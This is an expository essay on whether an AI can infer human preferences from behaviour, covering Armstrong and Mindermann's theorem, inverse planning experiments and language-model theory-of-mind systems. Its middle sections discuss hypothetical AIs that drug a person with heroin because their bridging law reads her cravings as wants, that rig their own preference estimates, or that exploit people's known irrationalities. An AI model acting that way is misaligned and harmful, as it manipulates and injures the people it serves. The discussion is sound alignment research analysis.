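Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for a person's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, and each of the short extra programs takes at most 500. Every compatible pair then takes at least 999,500 bits, and the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,500. If the sensible pair needs a further 20,000 bits to describe the person's biases, it takes 1,020,000. A common way to apply Occam's razor is to halve the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. The sensible pair would then be at least 2^19,500 times less probable than any degenerate pair.

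Simplicity also fails to distinguish the sensible pair from its opposite. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Adding the two minus signs takes very little code, so the description of a man who wants to stay dry and plans fairly well has almost the same complexity as that of a man who wants to get wet and plans fairly perversely.

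All this depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a billion characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, where the conversions they use add no more than some small constant c to a program's length. Defining a reasonable language in general is an old open problem, but the restriction doesn't seem to weaken the result much. Picking the highest of several rewards takes a simple loop in any ordinary language, and inventing the language with the "0" shortcut would require already knowing the sensible pair.

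Other measures of simplicity run into similar problems. The greedy pair is slow, because its planner has to run the whole policy once for each possible action, so a measure that also counts running time would penalise it. But Armstrong and Mindermann find that the indifferent pair does just as well on such measures, since its planner does not use the reward. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone still allows the greedy pair, and limiting that of the reward function alone still allows the indifferent one. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex excludes all three pairs, but one can then mix them, for instance by using the indifferent pair on wet days and the greedy pair on dry days.

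In machine learning, the usual counterpart of Occam's razor is regularisation, which penalises a model for being complicated. In an introduction to Armstrong's blog version of the result, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every form of regularisation. He thinks it suggests that regularisation would fail too, which seems as strong a conclusion as the proof supports.

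### How long the sensible account is

The sensible pair might still be as short as the degenerate ones, in which case simplicity would not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is longer. A proof would need an exact definition of a sensible pair, and anyone with that definition could simply search for a pair that meets it.

Part of their case is that biases involve a great deal of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a person has to specify how strong this tendency is in that person, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. On its own, this shows only that a sensible pair has a long description, and the policy has one too.

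Their more important claim is that a sensible pair contains information that is not in the policy. People who judge the same behaviour disagree about what is rational. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same actions. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey can also change what people report about their own values. Anyone who divides a policy into wants and biases therefore adds something of their own culture, personality and recent history.

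The evidence shows that judgements vary, but not how much this variation adds to the length of a description. Picking one of a thousand equally sensible accounts of a person would take only ten bits. The conjecture requires a very large number of separate choices, and nobody has counted them. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have failed for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality, though they admit this is not proof.

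Their overall conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. If the sensible pair were the shortest, its opposite would still be about as short, and an AI relying on simplicity would have no good reason to prefer one to the other.

### What a wrong guess could cost

An AI that doesn't know what someone wants might try to limit the damage by acting cautiously. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that there is a limit to how well this can work. They measure the damage by regret, which is the difference between the best result possible for a reward function and the result that the AI's policy achieves:

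Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here π is the AI's policy, not the person's. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions.

The example of the man with the umbrella shows why the figure is half the maximum regret. Suppose an AI decides whether he has his umbrella on a wet day. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the worst possible regret is 2. Always giving him the umbrella leads to a regret of 2 if having it is worth −1 to him and going without it is worth 1. Always taking it away leads to the same regret if those values are reversed. Tossing a coin keeps the average regret to at most 1, half the maximum, and no other policy can guarantee less. This is still a poor way to help him, and any sensible person would give him the umbrella because they would assume that people dislike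 getting wet.

The bound describes the worst case for an AI that makes no assumptions. In practice, engineers always make some, and the more likely failure is making the wrong ones. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn that a system trained on human behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for their values and optimise for them. Such a system would buy the woman more lottery tickets. Gorman and Armstrong add that identifying the irrationalities correctly is also dangerous, because an AI that knows them can exploit people.

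A common suggestion is to give the AI a prior, meaning an initial probability for each thing a person might want, and let it update on what the person does. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong replies that nearly the whole problem lies in the updating. The AI needs a "bridging law" that connects behaviour to preferences. One such law assumes that a person knows her own reward function and is noisily rational, meaning that she tends to choose what she prefers but sometimes errs. If an AI using this law gave someone heroin, she would ask for more, and the AI would conclude that she wants heroin. Heroin is also easy to supply, so drugging her would be an efficient way to satisfy the preferences the law attributes to her.

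Shah objected in the comments that this depends on the AI's design. If one part of a system estimates what people want and another part acts to get a high score from the estimate, the acting part will gain by rigging the estimate. Engineers can instead design a single system that treats the reward function as fixed and unknown. Such a system might try heroin on someone, wrongly conclude that she loves it, and give her more, but it would not aim to rig its own learning. Armstrong answered that the AI has no separate notion of rigging, since by its bridging law nothing has gone wrong. Both expect an AI with a false bridging law to learn the wrong thing, but they disagree about whether it would also steer people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

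A better law would be that people have an imperfect idea of their own reward function and are biased. Armstrong accepts this as true but says it is far too vague to use. Someone would have to specify how people are biased and what still counts as the same person after, say, brain surgery.

A complete policy includes what someone would do after drugs, propaganda or brain surgery. Armstrong gives the example of a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another. The agent may have always wanted to press the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may have always wanted to press the second, in which case the switch freed it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. All three interpretations fit the agent's program, even though the entire program is known.

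One commenter thought that biology could be used to decide, since a switch that lowers the agent's evolutionary fitness has damaged it. This would work if the agent's goal were to maximise its fitness. But humans have other goals, which is why many use contraception, so a switch can lower a person's fitness without making them act against their wishes.

### Why people seem to manage it

People constantly work out what others want, and they are often right. Someone can guess what a friend wants by watching her, hear her confirm it, and then use the guess to predict what she does next. This looks like what Armstrong and Mindermann prove impossible.

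Armstrong answers this objection in *Is my result wrong*. He suggests that people have an empathy module, E, which estimates preferences from behaviour, and a prediction module, P, which uses the estimate to predict behaviour. Evolution is "colossally lazy", he writes, so these modules differ little from person to person. Suppose that H and J are two friends of the woman with the lottery ticket, whom we can call K. Write h_K for the behaviour that they have seen, and ȟ_K for the same history as K knows it from the inside, including her own deliberations. Then in ordinary circumstances:

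E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

The friends agree with each other because their modules are alike, and K agrees with them because she uses a similar module on herself. The predictions are accurate because P evolved alongside E and takes E's output as input. All of this can happen even if the preferences cannot be read from behaviour alone, since the modules supply the missing assumptions.

Armstrong presents this as his interpretation and doesn't give evidence that two such modules exist. But his argument only requires that people share some way of attributing preferences, wherever it came from. The experiments on projection suggest what this shared method might consist of, but also that it varies with who is judging.

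If Armstrong is right, agreement between people is weak evidence that their judgements are correct in any further sense. Two watches from the same factory will show the same time even if both are wrong. The agreement does show that people share normative assumptions. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, these must go beyond simplicity, and people cannot have learned them from observation.

Armstrong therefore thinks that he and his critics are both correct. Nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without assumptions, but the assumptions that people share are enough to do it. He finds the critics' point more relevant when people judge each other, and his own more relevant to programming a powerful AI that could change the world in strange ways.

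People can easily supply such assumptions without noticing. Armstrong imagines programmers who build a detector for clickbait, meaning headlines that attract clicks for articles people don't really want to read. They collect examples, train a network on them, and adjust it until the results look right. They rely on their own empathy to decide which articles readers would click on and then regret, and again to judge the results, even though the work feels like debugging. Armstrong does not object to this, provided the programmers realise they are putting their own judgements into the system and check whether other people share them.

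### Whether a preference is a fact about a person

A reader called Veedrac raised a subtler objection. The theorem concerns mathematical objects, and adding two minus signs to them barely increases their complexity, but people are physical. Veedrac argued that Armstrong had not shown that simplicity cannot help distinguish a person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who is "optimizing nega-competently for a bad outcome". This seems plausible, because a machine that aims to get wet but reliably stays dry would seem to need extra parts, first to work out how to get wet and then to reverse the result.

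Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replies that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. This works well for predicting a program that plays Go, while treating things as matter that obeys physical laws works better for planets.

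Like Dennett's intentional stance, Armstrong's "preference stance" attributes goals to an agent, but it allows the agent to be bad at pursuing them. More importantly, Dennett's stance is for predicting behaviour, while the preference stance is for finding out what someone wants in order to satisfy it. Successful prediction can't show which preferences are right, because every compatible pair of preferences and planning method predicts exactly the same behaviour.

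Armstrong suspects that Veedrac's intuition comes from human empathy. Empathy makes other people look much more like they are pursuing good things imperfectly than pursuing bad things and failing, and this is the easiest interpretation for a human to reach. People once found it easy to explain thunder by saying that Thor was angry, though an angry god is far more complicated than electromagnetism. Similarly, an AI without human empathy might find it simplest to assume that everyone is fully rational. Armstrong quotes himself as saying that a superintelligent AI could know everything about human behaviour and still reach this conclusion, and adds that it "would not be wrong."

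This answers part of the objection. The man with the umbrella has only one brain, which both the sensible account and its opposite describe. Comparing the complexity of two imaginary machines doesn't show which description of his brain is right. But Veedrac could reply that a description is better if its parts match the parts of the mechanism. If nothing in the man's brain works out how to get wet and then reverses the answer, that counts against saying that he wants to get wet. The theorem doesn't address this reply, because it is about policies, which leave out how a person arrives at her actions.

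A commenter on *Is my result wrong* compared values to the files on a computer. Someone who could simulate every transistor would never need to mention files, and one could adapt Armstrong's proof to show that computers don't have any. Yet files are a good way to describe roughly what a computer does. The commenter thought values could be similarly useful under the loose assumption that people's actions serve their values better than most of the other actions open to them.

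The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorem shows that people want nothing, but it does less to show that a machine could find out what they want. The commenter defines a file as roughly what appears when someone clicks on the file viewer. Engineers designed that viewer, so they can say when it is working properly. The closest equivalent for values is human empathy, which nobody designed and nobody can yet write down. The commenter's loose assumption is also normative. It rules out the anti-greedy account of the man with the umbrella, but it isn't enough to tell which of the woman's actions are the exceptions.

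Other critics doubt that people consist of a planner and a reward function. In an exchange under Armstrong's post, one commenter argued that if nobody built an agent out of these two parts, then no way of dividing it into them is true, though some are more useful than others. People's answers to questions about what they prefer are evidence for this view. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single numerical scale can represent someone's preferences if those preferences satisfy a few axioms, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* maintains that essentially none of these conditions hold for the human judgements used to train language models. Those preferences drift as people give them and depend on context and wording.

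The model can formally accommodate this because a planner can be any rule, including one that produces the drift and the circles. Every person therefore fits some pair of planner and reward function. But a model that fits everyone equally well gives no reason to think that its reward function corresponds to anything in the person, so the critics have a point against phrases like "the true reward function", which Armstrong and Mindermann sometimes use. Giving up on a true answer does not make the task easier, though. The commenter wanted a useful division between planner and reward instead, and admitted that this requires many assumptions about how to measure usefulness. Armstrong's view of preferences as interpretations leads to a similar position.

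### Whether a few obvious assumptions would do

The same commenter also made a more practical objection. Even if assumptions are necessary, he argued, a few obvious ones might be enough, which would make the theorem correct but unimportant. That morning, he had picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich rather than stabbing himself. He said this one observation was enough to reject a reward function that scores stabbing highly.

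Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject. But there are so many others, many of them simpler than the sensible one, that excluding them all amounts to writing out the sensible one by hand. He asked to see the assumptions stated explicitly.

The commenter then proposed a scoring rule. An algorithm would look for the planner and reward function that best meet four conditions:

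1. Together, the planner and the reward function predict what people do.
2. The reward function by itself gives high values to what people do and low values to what they don't do.
3. The planner is simple.
4. The reward function is simple.

He would give most weight to the first and last conditions. But the indifferent planner with zero reward predicts behaviour perfectly, and no reward function is simpler than zero. It does badly only on the conditions that he would give less weight. To rule it out, he would have to give more weight to the second condition, which favours the view that people want what they do. If he gave that condition too much weight, the algorithm would infer that the forgetful man likes getting wet. The right weight depends on how often people act against their own wishes, which the algorithm was supposed to infer.

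Another commenter suggested looking for trades that leave a person worse off by her own standards. Suppose someone gives an apple and a coin for a banana, swaps the banana for a cherry, and then swaps the cherry for an apple. She ends up with an apple again but has lost a coin. If on another occasion she gives up an apple for ten coins, she evidently values coins, so the earlier trades look like a mistake. This test is more promising because it can find errors without anyone first specifying what the person should want. But, as the commenter acknowledged, it works only if she gets nothing out of the trading itself. The same problem arises with the woman with the lottery ticket, who also loses money most weeks but may enjoy playing.

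These exchanges show that assumptions which sound harmless can have large effects once someone writes them down, and that Armstrong's request for explicit ones was fair, but they don't prove that a short list of assumptions must fail. He never meant the theorem as a reason to give up on inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that there is a workable position between assuming noisy rationality, which is too strong, and assuming only simplicity, which is too weak. In line with that hope, the research agenda that Armstrong discusses in Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) would have people build in the assumptions, the definitions and the method of learning, and leave most of the inferring to the AI.

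Some researchers expect labelled examples to supply the assumptions. One commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* doubts that any special module is necessary, because a prison guard can see that a prisoner is trying to escape without feeling any empathy for him. A more direct method is to specify a planner, including its mistakes, and calculate which goals would have led it to the observed actions.

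## The case that theory of mind is planning run in reverse

Researchers call this method inverse planning. Observed actions raise the probability of goals that would have made them likely and lower the probability of goals that would have made them unlikely. Some psychologists think people reason about each other in roughly this way. They call their account Bayesian theory of mind, after Bayes' rule, which specifies how far evidence should shift a probability. If they are right, a programmer could write this reasoning as a calculation, at least for simple cases.

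### A walk to a café

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write the calculation like this:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms on the right for each goal and then scales the results to add up to 1. The first term comes from the planner, and the second is the prior. Baker and colleagues assume noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). The number β sets how reliably the person chooses well. With a large β she nearly always takes the best option, and with β at zero she picks at random. With a negative β she would tend to take the worst.

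Suppose a woman wants a coffee. Café A takes 2 units of time and effort to reach, and café B takes 6. The café she likes better is worth 10 units to her, and the other is worth 5. She goes to B.

| Her preference | Net value of A | Net value of B | Chance of going to B if β = 1 | Chance of going to B if β = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers A | 8 | −1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Prefers B | 3 | 4 | 0.7311 | 0.2689 |

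If both preferences seemed equally likely beforehand and β = 1, the probability that she prefers B is 0.7311 / (0.7311 + 0.0001), or about 0.9998. The odds that she prefers B would be about 148 to 1 if each café had cost her 2, and the extra effort of the longer walk raises them to about 5,900 to 1.

With β = −1, the probability that she prefers B is 0.2689 / (0.2689 + 0.9999), or about 0.21. Someone who tends to choose badly is more likely to walk to B if she likes it less than the other café. The observer draws the opposite conclusion from the same walk because he assumed a different planner.

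A planner can only compare the options it knows about. If she did not know that A existed and was going to have coffee anyway, she would have gone to B whichever café suits her better. In that case the observer learns nothing about her preference from the walk, and the probability that she prefers B stays at one half. Usually he won't be sure what she knows. If he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she has never heard of A, he has to weigh four combinations of preference and knowledge instead of two. With β = 1, the probability that she prefers B is then 0.88, down from 0.9998, and the chance that she has never heard of A rises from 10 to 23 percent. A small doubt about what she knows therefore weakens the conclusion far more than the noise in her choices does.

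### Aliens, food trucks and bags of candy

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this calculation. They showed 16 volunteers short animations of a circle moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, and told them the circle was a member of an intelligent alien species. Each of the 99 animations paused before the circle arrived, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

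In some clips, the circle had to go round a solid wall to reach either goal A or goal B, and the volunteers rated the two about equally until it had passed the wall. In others, the wall had a gap that gave a shortcut to B. When the circle went round anyway, the volunteers gave B a lower rating early on, presumably because a circle heading for B would have used the gap. Inverse planning predicts this, but a rule such as "it wants whatever it last moved towards" ignores the routes the circle could have taken.

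Baker and colleagues also compared several ideas of what a goal is. In their example, a woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs the other way. If she can have only one fixed goal, the calculation has to treat her as a very noisy planner. If goals can change, she may have changed her mind, and if people can have subgoals, she may have finished an errand. The version with changeable goals best matched the volunteers' ratings in this experiment, with β at 2.0 and a one-in-four chance of a new goal after each step. So whether a detour looks like a mistake depends partly on which goals the observer considers possible.

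The model in these mazes assumed that the circle could see everything, so the circle could not have false beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed that assumption. In its main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He can see a Korean truck, but a building hides a second parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who saw this judged that he most wanted Mexican food, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the hidden spot.

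There is no Mexican truck in the scene, so these people explained the student's path by something that existed only in his mind. The model reproduces their judgement by inferring his desires, his beliefs and what he could see together. Baker and colleagues compared it with a version in which people always know the true state of the world, a version in which walking takes no effort, and a formula that maps movements directly to mental states. The version with only true beliefs could not account for the joint judgements.

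In 2016, Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues gave the name "naive utility calculus" to the idea that people expect others to weigh rewards against costs. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children explain behaviour this way by age five.

The maze and truck experiments tested judgements about where someone is going. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested judgements about what someone likes, which is closer to the question of what the woman with the lottery ticket wants. They gave 85 undergraduates 47 cards, each showing the bags of candy that someone could have chosen and the bag that the person took, which always contained a candy called X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X.

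Taking a single X over a bag of four other candies, one of each kind, is strong evidence of liking X, because few people would do it unless they were very fond of X. Taking X and three other candies over a single candy is weak evidence, because almost anyone would. The model captures this by dividing the probability of the choice given a liking for X by the probability of the choice overall. The rank correlation between the model's ordering of the choices and the students' average ordering was 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jern and colleagues did not adjust any numbers to get this fit. When they used only the first probability, without the division, the correlation fell to −0.51.

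About half the students saw electric shocks instead of candy and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. The correlation was lower, at 0.90, or 0.93 if the model ranked choices by how likely X was to be the most tolerable shock. The averages also hide differences between students. For 21 of the 39 students in this group, a formula using just one feature of the choice, such as the number of shocks the person accepted, matched their rankings better than inverse planning did. Some students were therefore probably using a shortcut, though the best feature differed from student to student.

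The last of Jern and colleagues' experiments tested whether people expect others always to take the best option or to choose with some randomness. Seeing someone repeat a choice is further evidence of what she prefers only if there is some randomness in her choices, because someone who always takes the best option was bound to repeat it. Thirty people compared eight pairs of choices, with some pairs differing only in the number of repetitions. In every pair, they favoured the same choice as the model that assumed some randomness, so they evidently did not expect others always to take the best option.

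*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use such inferences when they have something to gain. In a treasure hunt, 222 people could watch a better-informed player at a small cost or explore for themselves at a larger one. Their behaviour correlated at 0.83 with that of a model that inferred the other player's goal and watched only when it estimated that watching was worth the cost. Models without one of those two abilities matched people's behaviour less closely. People watched slightly longer than the model did, and Ying and colleagues suggest that they were allowing for the chance that the other player's last move was a mistake.

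### Writing the mistakes into the planner

An observer who assumes noisy rationality will misread mistakes that people make repeatedly, as the lottery table shows. A two-dollar ticket is worth $2.40 to the woman if she enjoys the game, but only $1.50 if she is giving in to the immediate pleasure. With β = 1 per dollar, a noisily rational planner buys the ticket on 60 percent of Fridays in the first case and 38 percent in the second. After seeing her buy a ticket 52 Fridays in a row, the observer would put the odds that she enjoys the game at about 26 billion to one.

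An observer who knows about this kind of weakness can write a second planner that counts everything in the future at half its value. To a woman with that planner, the $1.50 ticket feels worth $2.40 at the counter, so she also buys it on 60 percent of Fridays. Both explanations fit the 52 tickets equally well, so the odds between them stay where the observer's prior put them, however long he watches her buy tickets.

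He could look for behaviour on which the two planners differ. Suppose that on Monday someone offers to block her card at the lottery counter on Friday. On Monday both the pleasure and the cost lie in the future, so the woman who gives in sees the ticket as a bad deal and may accept the offer if she foresees her own weakness, while the woman who enjoys the game would refuse. This is useful evidence, but someone still has to make the normative assumption that the woman's Monday choice reflects her goals and her Friday choice is the bias, rather than the other way round.

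Owain Evans and colleagues took this approach in a 2016 paper on "ignorant, inconsistent agents". They built planners with false beliefs, or with a tendency to overweight the present, and inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together. They also found that people explain others' choices by such false beliefs and biases. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) instead limited how much planning their agent does before it acts. The agent can therefore walk into a dead end, and an observer who assumes this limit can recognise the goal behind a failed plan.

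These planners contain only the biases that somebody thought to include. In a 2019 paper, Rohin Shah and three colleagues tried to have a machine learn the biases instead, by training a neural network to act as the planner while also inferring the reward function. In small grid worlds, they simulated people who were overconfident, underconfident, short-sighted, or prone to reverse their preferences as a reward came near. Someone with the last bias might prefer two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30, but take the single chocolate when day 30 comes.

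As Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan, the method fails if the machine only tries to match behaviour. It finds a planner and a reward function that together produce the right actions, but the reward function is meaningless on its own. When the researchers had an ideal planner pursue that reward function, it earned about zero on average under the simulated person's true reward function, which is what it would earn by pursuing a random one. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

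Shah and his colleagues tried two ways around the problem. One was to assume that the person is close to rational, by training the network on ideal plans first and then letting it adapt to the person's behaviour. The other was to give the network the true reward function in half of the environments, so that it could learn the biases there and apply them in the other half. Both methods worked only a little better than assuming that the person is perfectly or noisily rational. The comparison also made noisy rationality look worse than it is, because the researchers ran it through the same imprecise network that they used for learning biases. Shah had expected knowing the rewards to help much more than assuming near-rationality, and was surprised that on average it was only slightly better.

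Outside a simulation, nobody can look up a person's true reward function. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, a method from economics, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning that one does. But this works only for people who value a ticket solely for its chance of winning, which may not be true of those who play the lottery regularly.

Another difficulty is that an unbiased planner can always explain a bias away by adding detail to the goals. Shah's example is a person who eats cake and also wears a seat belt. A machine that assumes perfect rationality won't conclude that she cares about a long life but gave in to the cake. It may conclude that she wants to avoid violent accidents and does not mind dying of whatever cake causes. (Filan objected that caring about one's health is compatible with eating some cake, which is fair, and which also shows how quickly people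 bring their own standards to the question.)

How badly a wrong planner misleads the observer depends on the error. If his planner is right except that he assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1, he will think the woman's preferences are half as strong as they are but still rank them correctly. Getting the sign of β wrong reverses the ranking. Errors about how someone treats the future fall in between, and the lottery example suggests they can be serious. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate concluded from a mathematical analysis that even a mild error in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

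Economists have worked on much the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust published in August 2026, shows that economists and computer scientists independently arrived at the same formula for noisy choice. Researchers in both fields assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, and face the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The methods are still useful. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent.

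The economists explain the noise differently. In their models, a person always takes the best option, and her choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything she sees. On this view, the woman who walks to the worse café had a reason the observer missed, whereas if she is a noisily rational planner, she may have made a mistake. Both accounts assign the same probabilities to her choices, so the observer cannot tell from the formula alone whether she made a mistake.

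### Letting a language model fill in the possibilities

In all of these experiments, the researchers listed the possible goals, beliefs and actions in advance. That is easy with three food trucks, but nobody can write such a list for ordinary life. Two systems from 2025 use large language models to generate the possibilities instead.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model and Bayes' rule to infer what a person wants. The language model proposes goals she might have and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each goal. Bayes' rule then combines those estimates with what she did to calculate how likely each goal is.

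They tested the method on a puzzle like the one with the food trucks. Someone walks through a series of rooms towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, turns back past a Mexican restaurant and eats at a Chinese one. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. Each of twenty possible explanations started with a probability of 5 percent. All the methods below used the language model GPT-4o.

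| Method | Probability given to the best explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Language model with inverse planning | 48.4 percent |
| Language model reasoning step by step | 11.9 percent |
| ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning and acting | 3.7 percent |
| Language model answering directly | 1.2 percent |
| Reflexion, a method that reviews its own attempts | 0.3 percent |

Three of the methods ended up giving the best explanation a lower probability than it started with. ReAct and Reflexion raised the probability that the person preferred Chinese food, which is what the person ended up eating. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the combined method gave the Japanese-first explanation a probability of only 0.3 percent and put 41.8 percent on three explanations in which the person had weak or inconsistent preferences. Because GPT-4o dates from 2024, these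 results are better evidence for dividing the work than for what current language models can do unaided.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, give the language model more to do. Gelpí and colleagues fixed the structure of the calculation in advance, whereas AutoToM chooses which mental states to include. Given a story and a question about a character, it proposes a small model, perhaps with only a goal in it. It suggests a few values for each unknown, discards unlikely ones, estimates the remaining probabilities and calculates an answer. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another mental state, such as a belief, or takes in earlier events from the story. It scores each candidate model M for a question q by

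U(M, q) = −H − α × (number of mental states in M)

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain it is, and α is a small penalty for complexity. Zhang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on several theory-of-mind benchmarks.

The score favours models that have few parts and give confident answers, even if those answers are wrong. An observer who never considers that the woman might not know about café A is 99.98 percent sure that she prefers B. A model that allows for her ignorance is better, but it scores worse because it is more complex and its answer is less certain. AutoToM may often avoid this problem, since its language model can suggest including a belief from the start. But then the quality of the answer depends on how well the language model identifies the mental states that matter.

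Both systems use a language model, rather than an explicit planner of the older kind, to estimate how likely someone is to act in a certain way, given what she wants and believes. They still rely on assumptions about how people turn wants into actions, but nobody has written those assumptions down.

### Inferring values from other values

Even a perfect reading of someone's behaviour would reveal only a small part of what they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) notes that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, though nothing he has done shows it. An AI that learned only from his actions would have to guess how he felt about scorpions. He calls this the value generalization problem, and thinks it grows more serious as AI becomes able to create unprecedented situations.

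His solution is to extend inverse planning from actions to values. People want many things because they expect them to lead to other things. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens things that almost everyone values, such as health. He expresses the idea in a formula for the value of an outcome o:

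V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference it makes to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ, according to the person's own beliefs. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 15 percent to 5 percent. Her expected value is −5 with the vaccine and −15 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 10 to her even if it has no value in itself. An observer can also reason backwards from the vaccination to infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then infer what else she would do to avoid it.

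De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have neglected this because they usually represent a person's values as a single utility function, which records how much she values each outcome but not why. A machine using such a function might conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding, but it could not infer that she also wants to avoid the flu.

The formula does help with the lottery ticket. Most of the ticket's value to the woman who enjoys the game is in r(o), while all of its value to the woman who thinks her odds are four times what they are comes from its impact on her chance of winning. If the second woman learned the true odds, the ticket's value to her would fall from $2.40 to 60 cents. A machine that tracked their reasons for buying could therefore predict which of them would stop once they both knew the odds. It would need some evidence of those reasons beyond the purchases, which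 are the same for both women.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone to smoke if she values smoking only because she wrongly thinks it is harmless. The formula gives her values as they are and as they would be with better information, but it does not determine which the AI should serve. It also represents values as expected-value calculations, which assumes that the person plans this way. The woman who gives in on Fridays does not weigh the future that way, so the formula would not fit her unless someone added her bias.

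### Where the choice of planner comes from

Armstrong's objection applies to everything above. Inverse planning can infer goals from behaviour only after somebody has chosen a planner, and that choice is a normative assumption. Reversing the sign of β and of every value, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal, leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so an observer could not tell which version is right however many walks to cafés they watched.

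The experiments offer a partial reply because they use a different kind of evidence. Baker and colleagues chose the β that best matched what observers thought the student with the food trucks wanted, rather than estimating it from his behaviour, so it measures how reliable the observers took him to be. Anyone asked which café the woman likes better will say B. That answer is strong evidence against a negative β, which her behaviour could never provide. Fitting a model to human judgements takes the normative assumption from people instead of from the programmer, which is roughly what Armstrong wanted the interpreter for.

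But human judgements only partly settle which planner to use. Jern and colleagues tried two other common formulas for noisy choice on the candy cards, and the correlations were 0.97 and 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the original. A perfect maximiser did almost as well in their first two experiments, so they had to design the third to distinguish it. They conclude that the approach's strength lies in the general idea rather than in any particular planner. That supports the psychological theory, but a machine that will act on what it infers needs a particular planner, and planners that give similar results for candy may give different ones for addiction or debt.

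The tasks also left out the hardest judgement, which is whether someone would have been better off choosing differently. Participants said only where a circle was going or how much someone liked a candy. A close fit on these questions is evidence that people treat others as roughly sensible, but much weaker evidence about what they count as a bias. Evans and colleagues came closer to addressing this, but with a few biases they had specified themselves.

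Jern and colleagues gave every candy the same prior because their participants knew nothing about the candies. In real life people have expectations about what others like, and Jern and colleagues raise the possibility that people base these on their own preferences. They cite a 2013 study by Yesim Orhun and Oleg Urminsky, who found that people's own attitudes to political candidates influenced their judgements of what other voters thought, even voters who had chosen differently. If this is common, projection enters inverse planning through the prior. A model fitted to the judgements of people who never gamble would start with a low probability that anyone enjoys a lottery ticket, and 52 Fridays of ticket purchases would not raise it as long as a biased planner explained them equally well.

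## The case that projection can itself be an algorithm

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that a man who lets his own tastes shape his guesses about other people may be reasoning correctly, even though he seems to be making a mistake. If he doesn't know how many people enjoy lottery tickets, knowing whether he enjoys them himself gives him one case, which is weak evidence but better than none.

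### A sample of one

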